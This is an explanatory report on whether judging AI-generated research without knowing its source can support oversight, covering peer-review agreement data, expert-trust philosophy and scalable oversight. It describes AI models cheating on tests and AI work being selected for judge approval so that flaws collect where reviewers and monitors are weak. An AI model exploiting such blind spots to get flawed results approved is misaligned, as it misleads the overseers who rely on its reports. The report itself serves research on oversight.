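# Judging AI-generated research without knowing its source, as a basis for oversight

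## What source-blind judgment is, and the argument that starts from peer review

Source-blind judgment means judging a piece of work without knowing who or what produced it. Journals and conferences have long used it to assess research by people. AI systems now also produce research, including research on whether other AI systems are safe, and whoever commissions it needs a way to decide which results to rely on. An obvious option is to judge the work on its merits, without the author's name.

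Suppose a research manager at an AI company receives a forty-page paper from a team of AI agents (programs built on a language model that plan and carry out long tasks, running code as they go). The agents chose the question, ran the experiments and wrote the text, so the paper is AI-generated research, meaning work whose ideas, experiments and text come mainly from an AI system. The paper reports that a certain monitor catches almost every attempt by a model to cheat on its tests. The company can replace a slower human check with the monitor if the result is true, but relying on a false result would let cheating go unnoticed. The manager did not watch the experiments and works in a neighbouring field. She deletes the author line, sends the paper to three specialists and asks each whether the result holds. She then has to work out how much their approval should count.

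### Peer review and the meanings of "quality"

The manager has borrowed the procedure of peer review, in which specialists read a manuscript and advise an editor or a conference committee on whether to publish it. Porsdam Mann, Aboy and colleagues describe several jobs for peer review in *AI and the Future of Academic Peer Review*. Reviewers should check that methods meet the standards of the discipline and that conclusions follow from the evidence. They should catch statistical mistakes, plagiarism and invented data, and judge whether the work is original and significant. Their verdicts also shape careers, because hiring, promotion and grants depend on publications.

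In single-blind review, reviewers see the authors' names and affiliations, but the authors don't learn who reviewed them. In double-blind review, neither side knows who the other is. Only double-blind review is source-blind, and it is imperfect because it hides names but can leave other provenance cues. A provenance cue is any sign of where a work comes from, such as a name, an institution, an "AI-generated" label or a telltale style. The manager removed one cue by deleting the author line but left the prose unchanged, so any telltale style remained.

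A reviewer who calls a paper good may mean that its results are correct, that its methods are rigorous, that the idea is new, that the question matters or that the writing is clear. Papers often have some of these qualities and lack others. Chance can lead a careful experiment to a false conclusion or a sloppy one to a true conclusion. A reviewer who scored only accuracy would have rejected Copernicus's model of the solar system when it was new. It was simpler than the earth-centred model but at first less consistent and less accurate, as Hullman (2026) notes in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*.

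Hullman also distinguishes two jobs a human or machine reviewer might do. Integrity filtering checks that a work is what it claims to be, for example that its citations exist and its code reproduces the reported numbers. Epistemic filtering tries to judge the contribution's scientific value from signs such as an analysis plan fixed in advance or a result that survives changes in method. Failing an integrity check is a good reason to stop reading a work, but passing leaves its scientific value largely undecided. Hullman argues that decades of research on research have found no set of signs that is both necessary and sufficient for credible science.

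The manager cares much more about correctness than about the other criteria. A dull, badly written paper about a monitor that works would serve her well. A conference committee might rank the same paper low, and rightly so given the committee's aims. So whether a conference would accept a paper is a different question from hers, even when the same specialists answer both.

### Reliability, validity, bias and the base rate

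Suppose two reviewers, Ana and Ben, read the same ten papers, of which five are sound and five contain an error that invalidates the result. Both approve only the six papers that read smoothly, three of them sound and three flawed. Reliability is how far independent judges, or one judge asked twice, give the same verdict on the same work. Ana and Ben are perfectly reliable because they agree on every paper. Validity is how far a verdict tracks what it is meant to measure. Their verdicts have no validity because they approve sound and flawed papers at the same rate, three in five. Ben then sees the authors' names and approves a seventh paper because it comes from a famous laboratory, which is an example of bias, an error that leans in one direction.

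Agreement between reviewers therefore does not prove that they are right. Disagreement is more informative, because if Ana says that a result holds and Ben says that it does not, one of them is wrong. (If Ana was judging correctness and Ben novelty, both may be right, which is one reason to define "quality" before counting verdicts.) Hiding the names would stop Ben from favoring famous laboratories, but he and Ana would both still favor smooth prose.

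A false acceptance is a flawed paper that a reviewer accepts. The share of accepted papers that are flawed depends on both the reviewer's skill and the base rate, which is the share of sound papers in the pool before review. Suppose a reviewer accepts 80% of sound papers and 30% of flawed ones. If 50 papers in a pool of 100 are sound, she accepts 40 sound papers and 15 flawed ones, so about 27% of the papers she accepts are flawed. If only 10 are sound, she accepts 8 sound papers and 27 flawed ones, so the flawed share rises to about 77% even though her skill hasn't changed. This matters for blind review because a reader can often tell from a paper's source which pool it came from.

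### Judging the source and judging the content

People faced this problem long before there were journals. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, argue that humans have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation, some aimed at the source of a message and some at its content. Vigilance towards the source involves judging whether a speaker is competent enough to have true information and benevolent enough to mean to share it. This judgment can vary with the topic and the occasion. In their example, one might trust Joan about Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one.

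Vigilance towards the content means judging whether a message is believable regardless of who sent it. A logical proof is believable and a contradiction unbelievable whoever the sender is, but most messages lie in between, and the hearer has to test them against what he already believes. Sperber and colleagues think this takes him little effort, because he uses only the small part of his knowledge that he called up to understand the message. If the message clashes with what he believes, he has to reject the message or revise a belief. Suppose you believe that Gil is a doctor, and Lucy tells you that he is only 22. Either Lucy is wrong or Gil is not a doctor, and which you conclude depends partly on how much you trust Lucy.

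In source-blind judgment, readers can be vigilant only about a paper's content, not about its source. How much they lose depends on what kind of message a research paper is. Sperber and colleagues distinguish speakers who want to be believed on their word from speakers who want their hearers to see that the argument is sound. A paper does both. Readers can inspect its reasoning, but a sentence such as "we ran the experiment five times and report every run" is testimony, and a reader with only the text can check only whether it fits with the rest. That reader will miss an error that doesn't conflict with anything they already believe or have read in the paper.

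The philosopher Alvin Goldman put a related question about people who cannot weigh the content for themselves. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can have good reason to trust one of two experts who disagree, given that the novice has no opinions of his own in the field that he would dare to rely on. He lists five kinds of evidence:

- the arguments the experts give for their own views and against each other's
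- agreement from further experts
- appraisals of the two by other experts, including credentials
- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

Experts' arguments give a novice only limited help, because many of the statements in them are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that only experts can tell whether they are true. The novice can still watch how the debate goes. If one expert answers every objection and the other answers none, that is some sign that the first knows more. But Goldman warns against reading much into quickness and smoothness, since a skilled debater or a well-coached witness can have both without the knowledge. This warning applies with some force to language models, which write fluently about nearly anything.

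Agreement from further experts counts only so far as they reached their views independently. Goldman shows this with Bayes' rule, which says how much a piece of evidence should shift a belief. For a hypothesis H, what matters is the ratio

P(X believes H, if H is true) ÷ P(X believes H, if H is false).

When a second expert Y agrees with X, the novice multiplies this ratio by a second one, which is the chance that Y believes H given that X does and H is true, divided by the chance that Y believes H given that X does and H is false. If Y merely follows X, the two chances are equal, so the second ratio is 1 and Y's agreement adds nothing. This holds even if Y follows X only 40% of the time, provided that he does so equally often when X is right and when X is wrong.

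In the invented example where 10% of the papers in the pool are sound, the reviewer's approval raises the chance that a paper is sound to 23%. Approval from a second, equally skilled reviewer raises it to 44% if the two reviewers' mistakes are independent, but leaves it at 23% if the second only echoes the first. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, grants that simply counting the experts on each side is often a bad idea. But he objects that Goldman's formal argument rests on an illegitimate assumption and that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions does not hold in general.

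Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence, and he explains how someone with no expertise could use them. Today, only people who know astronomy can assess a forecast of a solar eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130, but on the day anyone there will be able to check it. If a forecaster is repeatedly right about such things, a novice can reasonably trust them without knowing any astronomy.

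Hiding the author takes away three of the five kinds of evidence: credentials, interests and track record. It leaves the arguments and the agreement of other readers. This may be a small loss for a reviewer who knows the field as well as the author does, because he can check the work against his own knowledge. The manager is closer to Goldman's novice. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later reply to Goldman, describes the choice in such cases as between assessing the issue yourself and assessing the people who testify. It calls the first option extremely unpromising for a novice, since the experts' training gives them such an edge.

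### Scalable oversight, and crisp and fuzzy tasks

As AI systems improve, even specialists may end up in the novice's position. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let weaker judges supervise AI systems whose work they could not check unaided. The alignment researcher Jan Leike prefers to speak of hard tasks instead of superhuman agents. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Leike, 2024) treats the two as more or less the same problem, since people want very capable agents for hard tasks, and hard tasks require capable agents. Most proposals break a hard judgment into easier ones. In debate, for instance, two AI systems argue for opposite answers until the dispute comes down to a single step that a human can check, and the human's verdict on that step decides the debate. Other proposals give the judge an AI assistant that writes critiques, or have people check the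 parts of a task and combine the results.

How well this can work depends on the task. A crisp task, such as a mathematical proof, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on whether an answer meets them. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, and competent experts may disagree about it. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, take the distinction from Leike and treat it as a spectrum. They add that a fuzzy task can still be easy to judge. People easily recognise a picture of a bus, for example, though nobody can write down exactly what makes it one. The difficulty lies with fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically wrong, and deciding what an experiment implies about a more capable future model may well be one of them.

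A single paper usually contains both crisp and fuzzy tasks. Checking whether the code for the manager's monitor runs is a crisp task. But the decision to rely on the monitor depends mostly on whether the cheating in the experiment resembles the cheating a later model would attempt, which is a fuzzy question. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, expects evaluation to be even harder for conceptual research, where the main available check is for humans to think about the work.

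### The argument

The argument against relying on source-blind judgment combines findings about peer review with claims about how developers build and train AI systems. The version below is a reconstruction, and no single author has made the argument in this form.

1. Expert readers who have only the text agree weakly with one another and miss many errors.
2. Part of the discernment that expert readers seem to show comes from knowing the source.
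3. With AI-generated research, readers either do not know the source or know it only through a label that distorts their verdict.
4. AI judges, meaning AI models that score, review or choose between pieces of work, share the weakness.
5. AI work is selected for approval, so its errors collect where judges are weak.
6. Assisted judging, for example with debate or AI-written critiques, does not fully repair this.

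Therefore source-blind judgment alone cannot carry the oversight of AI research.

The weakness of expert readers is not enough to support the argument by itself. If their mistakes were independent, a manager could consult more readers and let the errors cancel out, as in the step from 23% to 44%. But adding readers does not correct a mistake they all tend to make. The argument therefore also depends on the claim about selection and the claim about AI judges, which might otherwise serve as a cheap and endless supply of extra readers.

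Training a system on a judge's approval, or using that approval to choose among its outputs, favours whatever the judge approves, including errors. This effect is called selection pressure. If Ana and Ben's approval decided which papers an AI system learned to write, the system would learn to write smoothly, and the manager would learn even less from their approval than before. Bowkis and colleagues make this point about automated research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what their developers intend. Human authors also write to please reviewers, so the argument must be that the pressure on AI systems is stronger or that its effects are harder to see.

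The claim about knowing the source could support blind review or count against it. If a famous name only impresses reviewers, hiding it improves their verdicts. But if the name carries real information about competence and past accuracy, hiding it discards the kind of evidence Goldman valued most. Both could be true in the same field. The "AI-generated" label raises the same doubt, because it might trigger plain prejudice or might correctly warn the reader of a lower base rate of sound work.

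Even if every premise holds, the conclusion is limited. It has the least force for crisp work, such as a proof that can be checked line by line whoever wrote it. The word "alone" also leaves room for source-blind reading as one check among others. The most obvious check to add is process evidence, which shows how a result was produced. It includes logs, code and discarded runs, all of which the manager could ask for now.

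The opposing view is that blind review is the fairest test there is. Its defenders argue that the worth of a result does not depend on who found it, and that a reader who knows a machine wrote the paper will mark it down or up for reasons unrelated to the work. Human researchers already face this test, they say, so AI systems should too. The makers of the AI Scientist, a system that writes machine-learning papers, took this route when they sent its papers to blind reviewers. According to Sperber and colleagues, peer review is supposed to consider only content, but reputation too often influences it, and blind reviewing is supposed to prevent that. A defender can add that when blind reviewers pass a flawed paper, the fault lies with the reviewers, and that telling them the author's name would not have shown them the flaw.

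But the manager needs more than fairness to authors. Before Ben saw the names, he and Ana treated every author alike, yet they still passed three of the five flawed papers.

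## How well expert readers agree and how many errors they catch

The first premise is that expert readers who have only the text agree weakly with one another and miss many errors. Agreement is easier to measure than missed errors because it doesn't require knowing the correct answers. An organiser gives the same paper to two groups of experts who work separately, then compares their verdicts. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS did this with real submissions in 2014 and 2021.

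### Two committees for the same paper

Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, look back on the 2014 experiment, which they ran as the conference's programme chairs. They picked 170 of the 1,678 submissions at random for double treatment. They split the reviewers at random into two committees, and divided the area chairs (senior researchers who oversee the reviews of each paper) by hand so that both sides covered every subject. Each committee gave a paper at least three reviewers, and the authors answered the two sets of reviews separately. Four papers dropped out. The committees' verdicts on the other 166 were:

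| | Committee 1 accepts | Committee 1 rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepts | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejects | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 25.9%. That sounds mild, but two committees that reject most papers will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by asking how much of the possible improvement on luck the judges achieved:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

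The committees agreed on 123 of the 166 papers, or 74.1%. Committee 1 accepted 43 papers and Committee 2 accepted 44. If each had accepted that many at random, they would have agreed on about 61.3% of papers, mostly by both rejecting them. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore (0.741 − 0.613) ÷ (1 − 0.613), or about 0.33, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

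Researchers who heard the result were more struck that 43 of the two committees' 87 acceptances went to papers the other committee rejected. A rerun would therefore have replaced about half of the accepted papers. This estimate is imprecise because so few papers were accepted. *Peer Review and The NIPS Experiment* (Lawrence, 2015) estimates that between 38% and 64% of accepted papers would be accepted again, compared with 25% if the committees had chosen at random. The area chairs also knew which papers were duplicates, and Lawrence could not rule out that they treated those papers slightly better.

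*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment at the NeurIPS 2021 conference. The organizers duplicated 10% of submissions and gave each copy its own reviewers and area chair, none of whom knew that a second copy existed. Reviewing was double-blind, so the experiment tested judgment without knowledge of the source. Of 882 papers, both committees accepted 99, and exactly one committee accepted another 203. The committees disagreed on 23.0% of papers, compared with 35.1% if they had accepted papers at random, which gives a kappa of about 0.34. Rerunning the review would have replaced 50.6% of the accepted papers. The committees were about as inconsistent as in 2014, although submissions had grown more than fivefold since then.

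The 2021 figure slightly overstates agreement. It counts 118 papers as agreed rejections because their authors withdrew them after seeing the reviews, although neither committee had made a decision. Without those papers, disagreement rises to 26.6% and kappa falls to about 0.31. However, some authors put more effort into answering the reviewers who had given the higher scores, and in 50 cases they answered only those reviewers. This may have made the two committees disagree more than they would have from reading the papers alone.

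Duplicating hundreds of reviews takes a lot of work, so Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, tried to estimate the same quantity from the public scores of 36,113 papers submitted between 2017 and 2025 to ICLR, another large machine-learning conference. Huang fitted a statistical model that separates what a paper's reviewers have in common from what is particular to each, then simulated two committees for every paper that had received a decision. The simulated committees disagreed on 20% to 25% of papers, with no robust trend over the nine years. When Huang checked the method against the 2021 experiment, it gave a disagreement rate of 21.9% for committees of four, while the real rate was 26.6%. The true rate at ICLR may therefore be somewhat higher than the estimate.

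### Journals and grant panels

Agreement is also low among journal reviewers. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. Its main measure, the intraclass correlation, averaged 0.34, which means that differences between manuscripts accounted for about a third of the variation in scores. In the studies that reported kappa instead, the average was 0.17. That is half the NeurIPS value, though the NeurIPS value measures agreement between whole committees rather than single reviewers.

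The agreement figure of 0.34 may be too high, because studies that covered more manuscripts reported less agreement. Bornmann and colleagues take this as a sign that small studies are published only when they find high agreement. They found no difference in agreement between scientific fields. They also found no effect of hiding authors' names from reviewers, but only three of the 44 results in that analysis came from double-blind review, too few to settle the question.

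Reviewers of grant proposals agree about as weakly, though they usually know who the applicant is and are judging work that nobody has done yet. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, analysed 89,284 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found that the reliability of a single review lay between 0.18 and 0.29. Specialists in the applicant's field disagreed about 15% more than general panel members, although the researchers had predicted they would agree more. Funders may send specialists the hardest proposals, which would explain part of the difference, but the result gives the manager no reason to expect three better-matched specialists to agree. Replacing harsh or lenient reviewers wouldn't help much either, since reviewers' stable habits accounted for only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement. Most of the variation depended on the particular pairing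 of reviewer and proposal.

The most discouraging result comes from *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018), an experiment that imitated the review panels of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Reviewers scored 25 real applications, all of which had already won funding, and agreed so little that, according to the paper, the outcome seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the research proposed. If proposals are nearly equal in quality, reviewers have few real differences to agree about, and reliability falls towards zero however carefully they read. Across the full range of NIH applications, the averaged scores have a reliability above 0.6. The experiment shows that reviewers can't rank good proposals consistently, but it doesn't show that they can't tell good proposals from bad ones.

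At the other extreme, *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports very high agreement on applications to a European Union research scheme, even before the reviewers met to discuss them. It measured agreement by how far reviewers' scores lay from their average. Scores that bunch near the top of the scale lie close together whether or not reviewers can tell the proposals apart. Hesselberg and colleagues found a clear case of this at the Foundation Dam, a Norwegian funder, which had the smallest gaps between scores but also the lowest reliability. Somebody who has to choose between papers needs to know how reliably reviewers can tell them apart, rather than how close the scores are.

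### Adding more readers

If one review is unreliable, the obvious remedy is to average several. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts how much this helps. If *r* is the reliability of a single review, the reliability of the average of *k* independent reviews is

R = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The formula assumes that each score combines a part that all reviewers share and a part peculiar to one reviewer. Averaging the scores of *k* reviewers leaves the shared part unchanged and divides the variance of the peculiar part by *k*, because one reviewer's excess tends to cancel another's shortfall. With the journal average of 0.34, the reliability of the average score is 1.02 ÷ 1.68, or about 0.61, for three reviewers and 3.4 ÷ 4.06, or about 0.84, for ten. Hesselberg and colleagues used the formula to calculate that Norwegian funders would need 8 to 14 reviewers, depending on the funder, to reach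 0.75, a common threshold for good reliability. The funders used between three and five on average.

The formula can also be used in reverse to estimate the reliability of a single review. In 2021 the average initial scores of the two NeurIPS committees correlated at 0.575. With three or four reviewers on each committee, that implies a single-review reliability between 0.25 and 0.31, close to the figures for journals and grants. Cortes and Lawrence's estimate for 2014 was higher, at about 0.5. They modelled each score as the sum of the paper's quality, the reviewer's general harshness and the reviewer's private opinion of that paper, and found that after adjusting for harshness, quality and private opinion contributed about equally. Averages of three such reviews should correlate at 0.75 across committees, but in the experiment they correlated at only 0.55. One possible explanation is that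 the model's estimate of quality includes anything that makes a paper's reviewers agree, including their influence on one another.

Experiments with grant panels show how strongly discussion can influence reviewers. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Before discussion, agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08. After each panel had discussed the applications, agreement within panels rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05 because different panels had converged on different verdicts. A manager who watched one panel of three specialists reach a confident consensus could not tell that another three would have reached a different one.

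Averaging independent readers avoids that trap, but it doesn't solve the problem of Ana and Ben, the imaginary reviewers who both preferred papers that read smoothly. The formula counts everything reviewers share as signal. Suppose 0.24 of the 0.34 that reviewers share reflects whether the result is correct, and the other 0.10 reflects smooth prose. The 0.24 and 0.10 are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them.

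| Reviewers | Reliability of the average | Share of its variation due to correctness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.71 |

Adding reviewers helps at first because averaging reduces noise, but it doesn't remove their shared taste for smooth prose. That taste accounts for 10% of the variation in the average with one reviewer and about 25% with ten, and its share approaches 29% as the manager hires more. The panel looks most trustworthy in the last row, where this share is highest, because its average would come out the same every time.

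One such shared preference is for length. In a randomised trial at NeurIPS 2022, reported to the Peer Review Congress, people rating the quality of reviews gave longer reviews higher scores. Averaging the scores of a thousand such raters would give a very stable result, but it would still favour longer reviews.

### When experts may reasonably disagree

The philosopher Carole Lee argues in *A Kuhnian Critique of Psychometric Research on Peer Review* (2012) that expecting good reviewers to agree overlooks legitimate disagreement. An editor might choose a statistician and a clinician because each will notice things the other won't. Two reviewers from the same field can both value rigour and novelty and still reasonably differ over how to apply or weigh them. Lee argues that low reliability does not show that reviewers are arbitrary until someone has worked out how much of their disagreement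 is of this kind. Bornmann and colleagues cite a stronger view, that too much agreement is a bad sign because it means some of the reviewers were redundant.

After the 2021 experiment, Beygelzimer and colleagues contacted the area chairs and senior area chairs of papers on which the two committees had reached different decisions, and showed them the other committee's reviews. In 48% of the answers, the chairs said that the paper was borderline and that there had been no real disagreement. In 45% they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they conceded that the other committee had been right. The answers covered only about half of these papers, and the chairs who replied may be more diligent than the rest.

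Lee's defence fits the borderline papers and disputes over how much a contribution is worth. It does not fit another group of papers the chairs described, in which one committee had found a serious problem and the other had not. Some of these problems were incorrect proofs, and missing one is an error rather than a difference in standards. Other problems included methodological flaws and close resemblance to earlier work.

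The manager wants to know whether a monitor catches cheating, so she can avoid some legitimate disagreement by asking reviewers only about that. Cortes and Lawrence similarly recommend that conferences score rigour, originality and significance separately, because they suspect that reviewers giving a single "quality" score each weigh the three differently. The NeurIPS figures therefore probably overstate how much specialists would disagree about correctness alone, but it is unclear by how much, because the duplicated reviews do not isolate correctness.

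Even legitimate disagreement can make a procedure useless for a decision. Hesselberg and colleagues compare such a procedure to a thermometer. A difference of 0.3 °C between two readings taken moments apart is acceptable, but a difference of 3 °C makes the thermometer useless, whatever the reason for it. Similarly, if a different choice of specialists would have reversed the manager's decision to rely on the monitor, knowing that all of them were reasonable hardly helps her.

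### Errors planted on purpose

One way to measure how many errors reviewers catch is to insert known errors into a paper. Fiona Godlee and colleagues did this in a 1998 trial of blinding and signed reviews at the *British Medical Journal*. They took a paper that the journal was about to publish, inserted eight weaknesses in its design, analysis or interpretation, and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who returned a report mentioned two of the eight on average. Only 10% mentioned four or more, and 16% mentioned none. Reviewers who knew the authors' names found about as many errors as those who did not.

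In *What Errors Do Peer Reviewers Detect, and Does Training Improve Their Ability to Detect Them?*, Sara Schroter and colleagues (2008) tested 607 reviewers from the same journal on three papers, each with nine major errors. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 errors in the first paper. Some then received training, but it had little effect. The averages on the later papers were 2.71 and 3.0. Reviewers most often noticed a biased way of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60% of those who recommended rejection pointed it out, but fewer than 40% of the others did.

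These counts somewhat understate reviewers' ability. A reviewer who finds one fatal flaw can recommend rejection without listing the other seven, and a manager deciding whether to trust a result may need only one. The papers also reported medical research, and a machine-learning specialist may be better or worse at finding a flawed comparison between models. But all the planted errors were visible in the text, while a reader of the monitor paper would also have to worry about bugs in code that isn't shown and failed runs that aren't mentioned.

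Extra readers help less when they tend to miss the same errors. If each reader has an independent 25% chance of noticing any given error, three readers have a 58% chance of catching it between them, and ten have a 94% chance. But the results for biased assignment suggest that some errors are much easier to spot than others. Suppose each reader has a 50% chance of finding any error in the easier half, and no reader can find the rest. Each reader still finds 25% of the errors on average, but three readers together find only 44%, and no number of readers finds more than half. So the manager can't work out how many specialists to hire from the average detection rate alone, though that is the result these studies report most prominently. She would also need to know which errors specialists as a group overlook.

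*Publishing Without Journals* (2026) describes an older test in which researchers resubmitted published papers to the journals that had printed them. Only three of 38 editors and reviewers noticed. Nine papers went on to review, and the journals rejected eight, mostly for "serious methodological flaws". Either the first reviewers had missed real flaws or the second reviewers objected to sound work. The researchers had also replaced the authors' names and institutions with invented ones, so prejudice may account for part of the result. *Publishing Without Journals* also reports that Richard Smith, a former editor of the *British Medical Journal*, concluded in 2006 that peer review was poor at detecting either error or fraud.

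Part of the reason is that reviewers don't always try to check everything. On the 2021 NeurIPS review form, reviewers who chose the middle confidence level, "fairly confident", were stating that they had not carefully checked the mathematics and other details. Skipping those checks is a sensible use of time for unpaid reviewers with several papers to read. But the manager may see only a recommendation to accept and assume that somebody checked the proofs.

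Reviewers are no more consistent when they flag papers than when they score them. At NeurIPS 2021, reviewers could mark a paper for a separate ethics review. Among the duplicated papers, one set of committees flagged 23 and the other flagged 22, but both flagged only three of the same papers. A company that relied on readers to flag dangerous research would have reason to worry about this inconsistency.

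### Scores, citations and grants

Planted errors test one narrow skill, and a broader test is to follow what happens to papers after review. Cortes and Lawrence checked how often the 2014 papers had been cited seven years later. Among the 414 accepted papers, review scores had almost no relation to citations (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 is a perfect relation and 0 is none). Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was 0.22. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers had been good at recognising poor papers but bad at recognising good ones. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted papers.

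Citations are a doubtful standard for this report's purpose. A paper can attract many because it is useful, it is fashionable or others want to refute it, and publication at a famous conference itself brings readers. Comparing only accepted papers also removes most of the variation in scores, as comparing only the 25 funded grants did. The near-zero correlation shows that reviewers' scores did not predict citations among accepted papers. Nobody measured whether the papers were correct, so the scores may still have been related to correctness.

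A much larger study, Danielle Li and Leila Agha's *Big Names or Big Ideas* (2015), found that review scores do predict outcomes. It examined more than 130,000 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. Grants with better scores led to more publications, citations and patents. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer publications. The relation held when Li and Agha controlled for the applicant's publication record, previous grants and institution, so the reviewers seemed to be adding information beyond the applicant's reputation.

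The following year, the journal *eLife* published a reanalysis of the same data, *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*. It found that among the roughly 100,000 grants that reviewers had placed in the top 20%, scores did a poor job of separating productive grants from unproductive ones. Funders have to choose among these applications, since success rates are often as low as 10%.

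The two results are compatible. Across 130,000 grants, even a slight tendency for better-scored work to do better shows up clearly in the averages, while the outcomes of individual grants with the same score can still vary enormously. Li and Agha's evidence supports using expert review to raise the average quality of a large portfolio, but a manager with a single paper about a single monitor faces the uncertainty about individual outcomes that the reanalysis describes. NIH reviewers also see the applicant's name and record, so statistical adjustment can only approximate how well they would have done from the text alone.

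### Forecasting which results will replicate

A closer test of correctness is replication, in which other researchers repeat a study with new data to see whether they get the same result. Since about 2015, psychologists and economists have asked experts to forecast whether studies will replicate. Some forecasters answer surveys, and others trade in prediction markets, where a contract pays out if the study replicates and its price serves as the group's forecast. Michael Gordon and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Replicability*, pooled four of these projects, covering 103 published findings in the social and behavioural sciences. The market forecasts were right for 73% of the findings, and average survey answers tracked the outcomes about as well as market prices did.

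The US defence research agency DARPA took the idea further with its SCORE programme, which aimed to score the credibility of thousands of published claims in these fields. One of its teams, repliCATS, had small groups read a claim, estimate its chance of replicating, discuss their reasons and then estimate again in private. Hannah Fraser and colleagues reported in 2023 that, in a validation study, this method correctly sorted claims into those that had replicated and those that had not 84% of the time. In pairs with one claim of each kind, the groups had given the replicated claim the higher chance 94% of the time.

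These are the best results for human readers in this section. They show that experts reading published work know something about whether it is true, which limits how pessimistic the first premise can be. The procedure differs from ordinary peer review in ways that probably help. Forecasters answer one well-defined question, give a probability instead of a recommendation, and have their estimates averaged. In repliCATS, they make a private estimate after the discussion, so they are free to disagree with the group.

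But the forecasters were reading published papers with the authors' names on them, so some of their success may have come from knowing the source. Some may also have come from simple signs. Gordon and colleagues found that the strength of the original statistical evidence was related to whether a finding replicated, and years of failed replications have taught most psychologists to be wary of a surprising result from a small sample. Specialists reading about a new kind of monitor for AI agents have no comparable history of failures to learn from. An author who knows the warning signs can also avoid them without making the result more likely to be true.

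### Weak papers, strong papers and clear writing

Reviewers agree more often on bad work than on good, but some of that difference reflects high rejection rates rather than greater skill at spotting bad work. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* reports that pairs of grant reviewers agreed on 81% to 82% of the poorer applications but on only 33% to 35% of the best, and that expertise made no difference. In the 2014 NeurIPS experiment, a rejected paper had an 82% chance of a second rejection, while an accepted paper had only a 51% chance of a second acceptance. If committees rejecting about three papers in four had drawn lots, those chances would have been 74% and 26%. Both NeurIPS figures are about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement, so after accounting for chance, the committees were no better at rejecting than at accepting.

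Better evidence comes from the papers NeurIPS considers its best, which it gives a talk or a "spotlight". In 2021, two sets of committees reviewed the same sample of papers. One chose 29 for a talk or spotlight and the other chose 25, but they had only three in common. Beygelzimer and colleagues calculate that this was 8% better than chance, compared with 35% for ordinary acceptance. The chairs who make these choices also consider whether a paper will interest a broad audience, which may depend more on taste than soundness does. Still, committees that agreed to some extent on which papers were acceptable barely agreed on which were outstanding.

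Importance is hard to judge even when reviewers have a separate question for it. In 2014, reviewers marked whether each paper might have a major impact, and the two committees' marks correlated at only 0.27. The marks predicted later citations weakly, with a correlation of 0.16. Reviewers' confidence in their own reviews correlated more strongly, at 0.39 between committees and 0.25 with citations. Cortes and Lawrence think that confidence reflected how clearly a paper was written, since readers feel surer of a paper that is easy to follow.

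If they are right, clarity is among the qualities that expert readers judge most consistently, ahead of importance. This may do little harm in human research, because an author who explains an experiment clearly has often understood it. The manager cannot count on that when a language model wrote the text. Her specialists would probably notice a missing control group or a conclusion that plainly goes beyond the data. But if the flaw were unusual, or in a step they had no time to check, three clear and favourable reports would be weak evidence that it was absent.

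## How authors' names change the verdict, and when names are evidence

The experts who forecast replications so well could see who had written each paper. The second premise of the argument is that part of the discernment expert readers seem to show comes from knowing the source. Researchers have tested this premise by giving readers the same paper with different names, or with none, and comparing the verdicts.

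### Experiments on human reviewers

In the best-known test, published by the psychologists Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci in 1982, journals rejected eight of nine papers they had already printed. Peters and Ceci chose twelve articles by researchers in prestigious American psychology departments, one from each of twelve respected journals whose referees saw authors' names. They sent each article back to its journal 18 to 32 months after it first appeared, now credited to invented authors at places such as the "Tri-Valley Center for Human Potential". The journals detected three of the resubmissions. Of the 18 referees who reviewed the other nine, 16 advised against publication.

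Peters and Ceci did not resubmit any articles under prestigious names, so they could not tell whether the rejections came from prejudice against obscure institutions or from ordinary inconsistency. The journals rejected about 80% of what they received. If they had rejected the resubmitted articles at random at that rate, the chance of at least eight rejections in nine would have been 44%, even without prejudice. If the journals had been as consistent as the 2014 NeurIPS committees, which would have accepted about half of their accepted papers again, the chance would have been about 2%. It is hard to say which comparison is fairer. Referees may also have found the name "Tri-Valley Center for Human Potential" odd, not just unfamiliar.

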